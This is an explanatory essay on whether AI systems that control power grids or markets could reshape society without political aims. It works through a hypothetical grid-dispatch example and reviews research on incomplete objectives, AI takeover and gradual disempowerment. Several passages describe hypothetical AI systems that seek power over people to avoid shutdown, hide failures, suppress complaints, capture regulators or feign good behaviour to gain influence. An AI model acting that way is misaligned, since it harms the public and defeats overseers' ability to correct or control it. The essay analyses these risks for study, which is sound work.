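# Whether AI systems that control markets or infrastructure would need political aims to reshape society

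## What the question asks

Software already forecasts electricity demand, sets prices in online shops and trades on stock exchanges. People who study advanced AI disagree about whether a system that controlled a whole market or power grid would need political aims before it could change how a society lives. Rinesi (2010), in *The Care and Feeding of Your AI Overlord*, pointed out that humans have long practice in dealing with gods, kings and chief executives, but much less with an impersonal system that allocates money or manages the power supply. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, observed that writers had so far treated the risks of advanced AI as a technical challenge rather than a political one, even as machines moved from being tools to taking part in economic decisions.

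An imaginary region uses 1,000 megawatts of electricity in an ordinary hour. Wind and hydropower supply 600 megawatts at almost no running cost. A new gas plant near the town of Birch can supply another 500 at $35 per megawatt-hour, and an old plant in the town of Alder can supply 300 at $50. The engineers who used to run the grid kept the Alder plant at 100 megawatts around the clock, partly from habit and partly because the town depended on it. Then the utility lets an AI system control dispatch, which means continuously deciding which plants run and how hard, and tells it only to keep costs low. The system moves Alder's 100 megawatts to Birch. That saves $1,500 an hour, or about $13 million a year, which is $13 for each of a million customers. The Alder plant now runs only on a few cold evenings, and its owner soon closes it. Two hundred people lose their jobs and the town loses its largest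 taxpayer, while Birch grows.

The instruction in this story is close to ordinary practice. The United States Code defines economic dispatch as running power plants "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the operating limits of plants and lines. The US Department of Energy describes the process as an optimisation across a whole area, and in its 2005 report it credited dispatch with making more use of the most efficient generating units. Less efficient units, like Alder's, run less as a result.

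Engineers would call cost the system's objective function, the quantity that its makers built or trained it to minimise. Alder's decline is a side effect, which means that it results from pursuing the objective but is not part of it. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the policy institute RAND, raises the same worry about households, that an AI system might divert power from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's performance.

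### Motive, effect and authority

Whether anything political happened to Alder depends on what "political" means. A political motive is a desire for a particular outcome about who governs, what the laws are or how society is ordered, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The dispatch system has no such motive. It would have treated Birch the same way if the costs had been reversed.

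A political effect is a change in who governs, what the laws are or how burdens and benefits are shared, whatever caused it. Alder suffered one, since a million customers gained a few dollars each and one town lost its main employer. A drought, which has no mind, also has a political effect if it doubles the price of bread and brings down a government.

Political authority is a standing power to make decisions that bind others, which raises the question of what justifies that power. Alder cannot opt out of the dispatch order. People have argued over who should hold this power while agreeing on what it was for. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 called for federal reports on dispatch. Afterward, the Power Magazine commentary *Economic dispatch done best when done locally* described state and federal governments both examining who should decide which plants run, with either answer to be judged by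 whether it kept supply cheap and reliable.

Any of the three can occur without the others. A campaigner whose leaflets nobody reads has a political motive but no political effect. When a council allocates school places by lottery, the result binds families even though the draw has no political motive. Some would reply that the authority belongs to the council, which chose to hold the lottery, and a defender of the dispatch software could say the same about the utility that wrote its instruction. The dispute is partly about who holds the authority when people delegate a decision to a machine.

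### What "no interest in politics" can mean

Suppose Alder's council persuades the regulator to propose a rule that every large plant must run for a minimum number of hours each week. The rule would save the plant and raise the region's costs.

A dispatch system that pursues no political goal for its own sake might still work against the rule, because the rule makes it harder to keep costs low. It might draft objections for the utility's lawyers or produce forecasts that exaggerate the rule's cost. Defeating the rule would then be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it serves another goal. On the definition above, that is a political motive, even though the system's only ultimate goal is low cost.

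A more apolitical system would have no political goals, even as a means to another end. If the regulator adopted the rule, the system would treat it as another constraint, like the capacity of a power line, and find the cheapest schedule that complied.

The phrase can also describe a system that is unaware of its political effects because nothing in it represents councils, jobs or regulators. Some grid models look like this. Power Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports on models from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States whose training data are voltages, power and frequency rather than text. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, is trained on text that contains a lot about elections and planning disputes. A dispatcher built on one might predict Alder's anger quite accurately but give it no weight in its decisions.

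Whether a system is aware of politics is therefore separate from whether it has a political motive. It is hard to imagine an unaware system lobbying deliberately, though trial and error could in principle teach it behaviour that keeps regulators quiet, even if it has no concept of a regulator. All three systems could naturally be described as having "no interest in politics", but only the one that has political goals as means, and not for their own sake, would set out to stop the rule.

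### Two kinds of power, four degrees of control

"Power" can mean power-to or power-over. Power-to is the capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Someone who passes a driving test gains power-to because they can reach more jobs and shops, though nobody has to obey them. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the team but does not wrong it, because the team consents and benefits. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and on some accounts people suffer domination even if the holder never uses the power.

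Philosophers disagree about how power-over relates to power-to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes some who treat power-over as a special case of power-to, and others who think the word "power" has two meanings.

The dispatch system has a great deal of power-to, since it can route electricity anywhere in the region. It is less clear whether it has power over Alder's workers. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance, and a cost-minimiser has no will concerning Alder. The political scientist Robert Dahl required only that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do, and the system comes closer to meeting that definition when workers move to Birch to find jobs. The encyclopedia also describes a systemic conception, on which power lies in how social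 arrangements widen some people's options and narrow other people's, even if nobody issues an order.

How much a system can do also depends on how much people let it do unchecked. Engineers have graded automation by level for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Four levels are enough for this report.

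At the lowest level of control, the system advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes software that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Similarly, Choi (2026) calls the human operator the "Brain of the Grid" in *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from a US national laboratory.

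At the next level, the system makes decisions within limits that people set. Some electric cars in the Chinese city of Chengdu can sell power back to the grid. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a plan for AI to choose when these cars charge and discharge, subject to the driving range and battery level that each owner specifies.

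The system also decides without practical human review. People may keep a formal right to step in, but the decisions are too fast, too numerous or too obscure for them to use it. RAND describes AI helping to create a grid that operates second by second, much faster than operators can respond. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a level at which software involves its user only after a failure or before a risky step, and lists "meaningless approvals" among that level's open problems. At the paper's top level, the human is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. Those logs help only if someone can understand them, and an expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thought that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

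It is hard to say how many systems have reached this degree. A *Market Insight* from the consultancy Verdantix finds that utilities still make only limited use of AI for autonomous real-time control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats the broader judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* had already placed two research systems on its top level, so the answer depends heavily on what "fully" means. Knowing what tasks a system performs is not enough to determine its degree of autonomy either. People's Daily reports on a platform in Sichuan that handles forecasting, dispatch and market trading for a 10-gigawatt group of hydro, wind and solar plants. It could belong to any of these degrees, depending on whether staff must approve its schedules, may override them, or only see them afterwards.

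The furthest degree of control is owning assets, which the autonomy scales do not cover. An AI system that owned power plants or large sums of money, presumably through a company, could keep the revenue, buy more assets, and refuse to sell. Bales considers a system that directs human labour simply by getting rich and hiring people. Ownership changes who can stop the system, because a utility can cancel its contract for dispatch software but has no such contract with the owner of the plants.

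These degrees measure how free a system is from human checks, not how large its effects are. If tired operators accept every recommendation, an advisory system moves as much electricity as one that gives commands directly.

### When a change counts as reshaping society

The question matters only if "reshape" means a lasting change in livelihoods, in institutions or in who makes decisions. If disruption were enough, any large blackout would qualify. One rough test is to imagine that the operators switch the system off tomorrow and ask whether life would return to what it was. After a four-hour power cut, it mostly does. In Alder it would not, because the plant has closed and the younger workers have left. A single town is not a society, and no exact number of towns is the threshold, but a region in which dozens of towns grew or emptied in this way would count as reshaped.

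A change in who decides can count as reshaping society even if every household's bill stays the same. Suppose the regulator stops holding hearings about dispatch because no one on its staff can evaluate the system's choices any longer. The regulator has then lost one of its functions, and the public can no longer use those hearings to object.

Bales uses "incapacitation" to mean the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and social ties, and "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The threshold here is much lower than either, and it includes changes for better or worse. Birch's residents, for example, might welcome everything that happened.

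### Where the views divide

One view is that an AI system with ordinary goals would reshape society if it had enough control. On this view, a system in charge of a society's electricity or capital would remake livelihoods just by doing its job, and many smaller systems might do so together. How ordinary the goals can be is disputed. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain power, but he thinks systems with narrow goals would be unlikely to deprive humanity of much of its influence over civilisation, and he calls the case for more radical outcomes speculative.

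Another view, often associated with the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that controlling markets or infrastructure is political in itself, because deciding who gets electricity, credit or goods is an exercise of authority whatever the decider's aims. Its supporters care less about the system's aims than about who gave it the right to decide.

Sceptics doubt that such control would last without political support, since governments can regulate, seize or disconnect whatever they see as a threat. They argue that a system would eventually need allies, favourable laws or force to keep its position, and so would have to engage in politics.

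The same writer can be drawn to more than one of these. Rinesi, for example, stressed how impersonal such systems are, but also thought that ideology and politics override engineering once people see a system as critical to their society.

Three questions of fact separate the views. The first is whether large and lasting effects arise without political motives, as in Alder, or whether a closer look at real cases usually reveals someone who wanted the result. The second is whether ministers who fear what a dominant employer or supplier might do with its money will accommodate it even if it never lobbies them. The third is whether economic goals produce political ones, so that a system built only to cut costs would end up campaigning against the rule that saves Alder's plant. If it would, the kind of system the first view describes, which changes society while staying out of politics, may not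 stay out for long. The claim about authority depends less on evidence than its rivals do, because a town can ask what entitles a machine to decide its future whatever the answers to these questions are.

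## The view that ordinary goals and enough control suffice

Nobody at the utility wished Alder any harm, and the dispatch software contained nothing about the town. On this view, the same thing could happen to a whole society for the same reason. The argument for a single capable system runs as follows:

1. The system controls something that many people depend on and cannot easily replace, such as electricity or credit.
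2. Its objective leaves out much of what those people value.
3. It optimises hard, which means that it keeps rearranging what it controls for as long as any change improves its score.
4. It therefore changes those people's lives as a side effect of doing its task.

The argument's main attraction is that none of its premises involves a political motive. But the last step follows only if something connects what the objective omits to what it includes. Otherwise, a system could run the water supply with no instructions about public libraries, optimise as hard as possible and still leave every library open.

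### Early versions

Rinesi thought the world already had such a system in the financial markets, the AI overlord of his title. He described them as the most powerful system for allocating resources in history, though perhaps not a self-aware one. He took some comfort from their record, since societies with useful ties to markets are generally wealthier and happier than those without. But he worried that every algorithm rests on assumptions and gives wrong, sometimes very bad, answers once those assumptions stop holding. Few politicians or voters understand markets well enough to repair them when that happens. He suspected that a self-aware machine that could talk, even a megalomaniac one, would be easier to deal with than the markets.

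Markets are an awkward example, though, because a market has no single objective and the people who trade in it have political motives of their own. Rinesi's essay makes it plausible that an impersonal way of allocating resources can shape a civilisation, but it offers little evidence about what a machine with one goal would do.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the argument its best-known form in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI he imagined neither hates nor loves people, but it can use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He was writing about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, and he thought it could do without robot armies, blackmail and economic pressure. It could ignore politics because nobody would be able to stop it, whereas people could stop any dispatch system.

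A later version is easier to apply to power grids. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to Yudkowsky, printed a list of claims, including one about opportunity cost, what someone gives up by choosing one option over another. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gives up some paperclips by leaving people alive. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case about energy, which living things store in large amounts. In Alder, keeping the old plant running had an opportunity cost of $1,500 an hour.

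Yudkowsky also warned against inferring an outcome from ability alone. *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, an Alignment Forum page, reproduces his example of a superintelligence that could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. It does not follow that the future will be full of them, because being able to bake them does not imply a motive to. "Motive" here covers any goal, political or not. So even on Yudkowsky's account, control alone does not suffice, and the argument depends on what the objective rewards.

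### What happens to the things an objective omits

The second premise has a parallel in law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who design AI objectives with people who draft contracts, because both have to turn what they intend into something they can write down and apply. A contract between a utility and a plant owner might cover price, volume and penalties but not the town's apprenticeships. The engineers who used to run Alder's grid protected those apprenticeships without thinking about it, by keeping the plant on. An optimiser that has only the written objective would not take them into account.

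Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an objective is incomplete. In their model, a person values several things and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one thing means less of another. Each thing also has a minimum level. The person gives a machine an objective that rises with some of these things and leaves out the rest, and the machine maximizes that objective.

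The paper's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, everything its objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose the machine has settled while something omitted is still above that level. The machine could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on something the objective includes, and score higher, so it had not yet reached its best state.

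Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between cheap electricity, x, and everything else it values, y. Its welfare is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before.

| Electricity (x) | Everything else (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A system told only to maximise x ends in the bottom row, with welfare of 10 and nothing left of y. Moving the last unit adds about 0.05 to welfare through cheaper electricity and subtracts 1.0 through the loss of everything else. The system moves it anyway because its objective includes only x. But if the society starts in the top row, welfare rises a lot at first, until the resources are evenly split, and people who judged the system by its early results would have good reason to leave it running.

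Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a mathematical model of a hypothetical online platform. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and the community's well-being, but set the recommendation system to maximise only the first two. Total welfare rises, levels off and then drops, whichever two of the four the designers choose.

A second theorem concerns unlimited losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can push people's welfare below any given level, but only under further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one thing the objective leaves out must have a low enough floor. The electricity example does not meet the second condition because y cannot go below zero, which keeps welfare from dropping below 10. They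 also note that reaching the floors may not be a bad outcome, so how bad the outcome is depends on where the floors are. A law that guarantees every household enough power for heating, for example, raises one of them.

An objective can also fail by rewarding something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that earns a small reward for an intermediate stage as well as a large one for the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the system must then wait about 1,000 time steps before trying again, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 points per time step. Pursuing the goal averages about a tenth of a point per time step, so the highest-scoring policy is to stay at the intermediate stage forever and never reach the goal. The result depends on that long wait, but it means that a designer who included everything that matters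 could still get a bad outcome from a slight error in the weights.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem closes the gap in the four-step argument by assuming that everything people value draws on the same limited resources. The Alder plant fit this assumption because it cost money to keep running, but the libraries in the water company's area do not, since closing them would not make the water any cheaper. Some things left out of the objective improve along with it. If Birch's new plant burns less gas per megawatt-hour, cutting costs also cuts pollution. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions exclude such cases once the available resources are fully in use.

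Real systems also run out of options long before they reach a theoretical maximum. Once the dispatcher has moved Alder's 100 megawatts to Birch, it can do little more to the town. It cannot sell the school's land or cut the council's budget, even if that might save money. A system that owned companies and could buy land would have more options, so the third premise becomes more plausible as a system moves from dispatching power towards owning assets.

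The least realistic assumption is that nobody ever changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that designers revise objectives constantly, and they study two remedies. The first is to make the machine hold constant everything the objective leaves out. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that protecting a large and unknown set of things is difficult. The second is for people to check the results at fixed intervals and either change the objective or switch the machine off.

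Correction works in their model if people put the things that currently matter most into the objective, and if the machine never destroys an omitted thing without gaining something in return. The machine must also change the world only a little between reviews and leave people able to change its objective. In the electricity example, suppose the society starts in the top row and reviews the system after every ten units. It would see four improvements and then a slight drop, from 14.14 to 14.07, and could change course having lost almost no welfare. If the first review came after 90 units, welfare would already be down to 10. Moving the resources back might not help much if y had included a power station and the town around it.

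No schedule of reviews solves the further problem of combining several people's preferences. The model contains one person with one measure of welfare, and the paper leaves this problem to future work. Alder's workers and the region's customers have no agreed measure for judging when the optimisation has gone too far.

### From changing lives to taking power

An AI system that closes a power station changes people's lives, but it does not obviously disempower them in any larger sense. Bales examines how an argument might get from such effects to that larger disempowerment. He assumes not only that AI systems will gain power but also that they will not care about human flourishing.

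Bales rejects the argument that powerful AI must mean powerless humans, since whenever someone gains power someone else loses it. He says the argument shifts between two senses of "power". Illegitimate power-over always has a loser. But people usually expect AI systems to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the claim that things like money and technology help with almost any goal, and those things give a system power-to, the ability to achieve its goals. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and opportunities, and the patients benefit too.

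Bales finds two better routes to the conclusion. An AI system might seek power over people because their labour is useful to it, or because they might otherwise shut it down or build a rival. Alternatively, it might harm them without trying to control them, by using up resources they need or altering their living conditions. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons a forest determines what later generations can do and what they must endure. This second route has the same structure as the side-effect argument and is the one that applies to AI control of a power grid.

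Bales distinguishes three losses that can occur separately: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He considers only domination in which a system actually uses its power. A rich AI system that hired people might dominate them without incapacitating them, since a job can leave someone able to build a decent life. To protect itself from humans, a system might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies from them, much as governments already do. People could also be largely disenfranchised while living well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

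### How broad the goal has to be

According to Bales, whether AI power leads to the last two losses depends largely on the scope of the system's goals. His example is a share-trading system, which would have a narrow goal if it had to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade, and a broad goal if it had to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system that pursued the broad goal without restraint would have reason to get as much work out of people as possible and to suppress even minor interference, since any interference would slightly reduce the money it made. A system with the narrow goal would have little use for control over civilisation.

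Bales's distinction between broad and narrow goals complicates the claim that ordinary goals suffice. His example of a dangerously broad goal is making money, which is ordinary in content but can be unlimited in scope. He regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals. He allows that narrow goals might be enough if taking control were very easy, because a group of AI systems could then agree to seize control and use it to serve every member's goal, however small. He thinks this would take strong assumptions about the systems' power and ability to coordinate.

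Whether a system would seek power over people also depends on how capable it is. A weak system could not gain that power, and a sufficiently strong one might not bother, because it could do all the work better itself and people would pose no threat to it. Power over people is worth having only in a middle band of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves fairly smoothly, it will presumably pass through this band at some point, though it might later leave it and no longer have a reason to control anyone. Others might deny that the band exists, on the grounds that any machine able to control humanity would already be too capable to need to. The side-effect route does not depend on whether the band exists, because a system can take resources that people need even if those people are neither useful nor a threat to it.

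Bales also doubts that force would be the best way to get what people have to offer. Even the winner of a war suffers losses, and nations often do better by trading. An AI system that attacked humans would risk retaliation from them and from the AI systems on their side. The evidence that trade makes peace more likely is mixed. Bales cites a 2008 study by Martin and colleagues, who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many countries can raise it by making each less dependent on any one partner. He takes this to suggest that trade with AI would do most for peace if there were only one advanced system.

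A powerful AI system that preferred trade could still do harm. Critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions, which include the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and China's Belt and Road investment programme of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. Bales accepts that AI systems might use economic pressure in the same way, but he thinks proponents of the argument must then explain how those ties would disempower people, which is harder than explaining how an army would. They would need to give this explanation for a system that controls credit or electricity.

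He calls the case for radical disempowerment speculative because it assumes so much. He lists ten claims that bear on it, including that some AI systems will have broad goals, that humans will hand them a lot of power, and that force will work better for them than cooperation. The outcome does not require all ten to be true, and it would not be certain even if they were. He is inclined to be sceptical of apocalyptic predictions when the evidence is this thin, though he does not argue for that position.

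Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends a much stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that AI capable of this is possible by then, that competition will lead people to build it, and that giving it the right goals is a hard technical problem. His last premise is that such an AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so would serve a wide range of goals. That is a political motive, even if only as a means to other ends. Dung therefore gives up what made the side-effect argument attractive, that the system did not need to aim at power over anyone.

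### Whether a narrow task stays harmless

Bales's claims about scope lead to an objection. If systems with narrow goals need few resources and do not aim to run civilisation, then a system that only dispatches electricity or only scores loan applications should be safe to leave alone.

The objection confuses the scope of a system's goal with the scope of its control. The goal of Alder's dispatcher is narrow by Bales's standard, because each decision concerns the cheapest way to supply one region for the next hour. But it makes 8,760 of those decisions a year, for a million customers, and together they close the plant, though no single one would. Similarly, a lending model might predict only whether an applicant will repay. If most of a country's banks use it and it leads them to reject nearly every small shop in one district, the district loses its shops, even though each decision concerned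 only one applicant.

Bales reasons that systems with modest goals would have modest needs and so would leave people enough to live on. This reasoning applies to systems that gather resources for themselves, but the dispatcher gathers none. It affects Alder by deciding where other people's electricity comes from, so its small needs don't protect Alder. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, which the dispatcher has not done, so it isn't a mistake that his argument doesn't cover this case.

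Bales also concedes that narrow goals are safe only if there are not too many systems pursuing them. Many AI systems that each took a little could together leave people without what they need, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field even though each one eats very little. Similarly, many systems that each used a little power over people might together incapacitate or disenfranchise them, even if none aimed to. Bales says that modelling how so many systems would interact would require a separate paper, and he sets aside this possibility, which is where writers on gradual disempowerment start. His doubts about radical outcomes therefore do not extend to AI that is spread across a whole economy.

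The objection is partly right, because a system with a narrow task and no political goals has no reason to resist a correction such as the minimum-hours rule. How much such a system changes a society then depends on whether people notice the harm, can agree on a remedy, and act before the damage is permanent. A regulator might have saved the plant by reviewing the schedule every month, but a review every five years would have come after the plant was gone.

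## The view that many systems doing their jobs could displace human influence

Some writers think a society is more likely to lose control of its future through the combined effect of many narrow systems, the case Bales set aside, than through a seizure of power. Firms, ministries and households each hand some work to software because it does the work better or more cheaply. After enough of these choices, people have little say over what the economy produces or what the government does, even though no system had a large-scale goal. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such risks systemic and note that they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

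### Targets that stand in for what people want

In *What failure looks like*, an early version of this view, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure over a short period and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded.

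Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen this gap. A police force might use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The system would at first prevent crime, but hiding failures and suppressing complaints might eventually prove easier. Companies would start by earning profits from things people want and end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. In Alder's region, closing the plant was a success by the easy measure, the average electricity bill.

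People can fix a bad measure once they notice it. Christiano thinks this will work for a while, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and people delegate them too, to systems that again pursue something easy to measure. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because many people really will be getting richer and the forces taking control from them will look a lot like ordinary lobbying or mismanagement.

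The other half of his post describes a "bang", in which training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour earns it. After a war or a cyberattack, many of them might stop cooperating at the same time. Such systems would have political motives, at least as a means to other goals, so only the whimper fits the view that ordinary tasks are enough. The whimper does include companies that capture regulators, but software could arrive at that result by trial and error without any concept of a regulator.

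### Competition that nobody directs

Christiano says little about why people would keep handing over decisions. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, explains it mainly by competition. In his story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another because they can agree deals faster that way. Together they form what he calls a production web, a network of firms that can keep running without outside input. It sells people plenty of cheap goods, but much later it uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

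Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. By the time people want to shut the web down, governments can do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

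All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more remains, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. He concludes that correcting or closing one company would not change the outcome much, and that people would also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

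Three stories by one author are not evidence that the ending is likely. The mechanism also has a gap, because a fully automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could compete just as hard and then pay them its profits, which they could spend on farmland and water. Critch avoids this by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque sets of parameters left over from early training. His ending therefore needs both competition and machines that do not quite serve their owners.

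### How people steer a society without trying to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a more general account of what people would lose. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power. The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
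2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
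5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its profits to change a law.
6. If several systems drift far enough, especially together, people become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive.

Most of what is new in the argument is the idea of implicit influence, which is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Workers use influence explicitly when they strike. But even an employer whose staff never strike has to pay them enough to live on and needs someone to have taught them to read. The engineers who used to keep the Alder plant running also had implicit influence, because the grid needed human operators and those operators cared about the town.

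Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. A belief or custom that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, an idea can survive without healthy human followers.

### A larger economy and a smaller share

The present economy depends on people as both buyers and workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. People can afford to buy things largely because other people pay them to work.

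Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might eventually do almost any mental work, including whatever displaced workers would have moved to. Several pressures push firms to replace people with software. Companies whose staff check every decision are slower than those that let software decide. A firm can copy a program for the cost of the computing, whereas a new expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. If young people expect a profession to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on the software.

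Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to the owners of land, buildings, shares and other capital. AI then raises total income to 1,000, while total wages stay at 60. The government taxes all income at 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 940 |
| Wages as a share of income | 60% | 6% |
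| Tax on wages | 18 | 18 |
| Total tax | 30 | 300 |

Workers' share of income has fallen from 60% to 6%, though they can still buy everything they could before if prices have not changed. A business that ignores wage-earners now loses very little of its possible sales, when it once would have lost most of them. This is the core of what the paper calls relative disempowerment. People may live comfortably, perhaps with government payments on top of their wages, while the economy increasingly produces things for someone or something else.

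In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Rising prices are one possible cause. Suppose workers spend 15 of their 60 units of income on housing and energy, and automated factories and data centres bid up the price of land and electricity fivefold. The same housing and energy would then cost 75, more than the workers earn. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might stop making resource-intensive goods that only people want, even while entertainment stays cheap.

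The step from relative to absolute loss is the less certain part of the economic argument. It requires AI-run businesses to compete for the scarce things people need, and governments to let them. A price cap or a reserved supply of electricity for homes would block it, so the argument also needs a reason why governments would not introduce such measures.

### A state that needs fewer citizens

Governments, too, have looked after people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. In the example above, wages supplied 18 of the government's 30 units of tax before the change and 18 of its 300 afterwards. Losing all its tax from wages would once have ruined the government, but would now reduce its revenue by 6%.

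Rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue, are the main precedent. They can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families without relying much on ordinary taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same parallel but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich by world standards. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since a ruler with oil money can pay for comfortable lives while conceding little power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one with a large oil income, so a government's need for taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps it responsive.

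Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated forces to weaken that check. AI surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they grow. AI systems might draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could not follow them without AI help. Elections could continue even if politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

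### Where the politics remains

This scenario still involves a lot of politics, and the executives behind corporate influence campaigns have political motives. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to press governments and shape public opinion in favour of automation. They point out that AI developers already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and they cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a precedent.

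In this argument, each AI system may do exactly the job its owner gave it, without coordinating with other systems to seek power. This only partly supports the claim that ordinary tasks are enough to reshape society, because some of the people who profit from the systems have political aims, even though the systems need none.

Parts of the process could run without any lobbying. Firms' hiring decisions alone would lower labour's share of income, which would automatically make the government rely more on other revenue. Governments also depend on private investment, so they might accommodate automated firms without being asked. Lobbying mainly helps to explain why legislators would not reverse the process once voters complained.

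Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one social system can easily make up for the loss of human influence in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, households come to depend on the government instead of employers, at a time when the government depends less on households.

### Who owns the other 940 units

In the example, capital receives 940 units of income. Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is based on the fact that someone has to own that capital. If AI systems own nothing, all 940 units go to human owners. Competition does not force people to give AI systems property, since an owner can let a system invest without supervision and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, they might drive each other's pay down to the cost of running them, because people can make more of them quickly. Governments could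 also tax whatever was left. A 50% tax on the 940 units would raise 470, nearly eight times the total wage bill.

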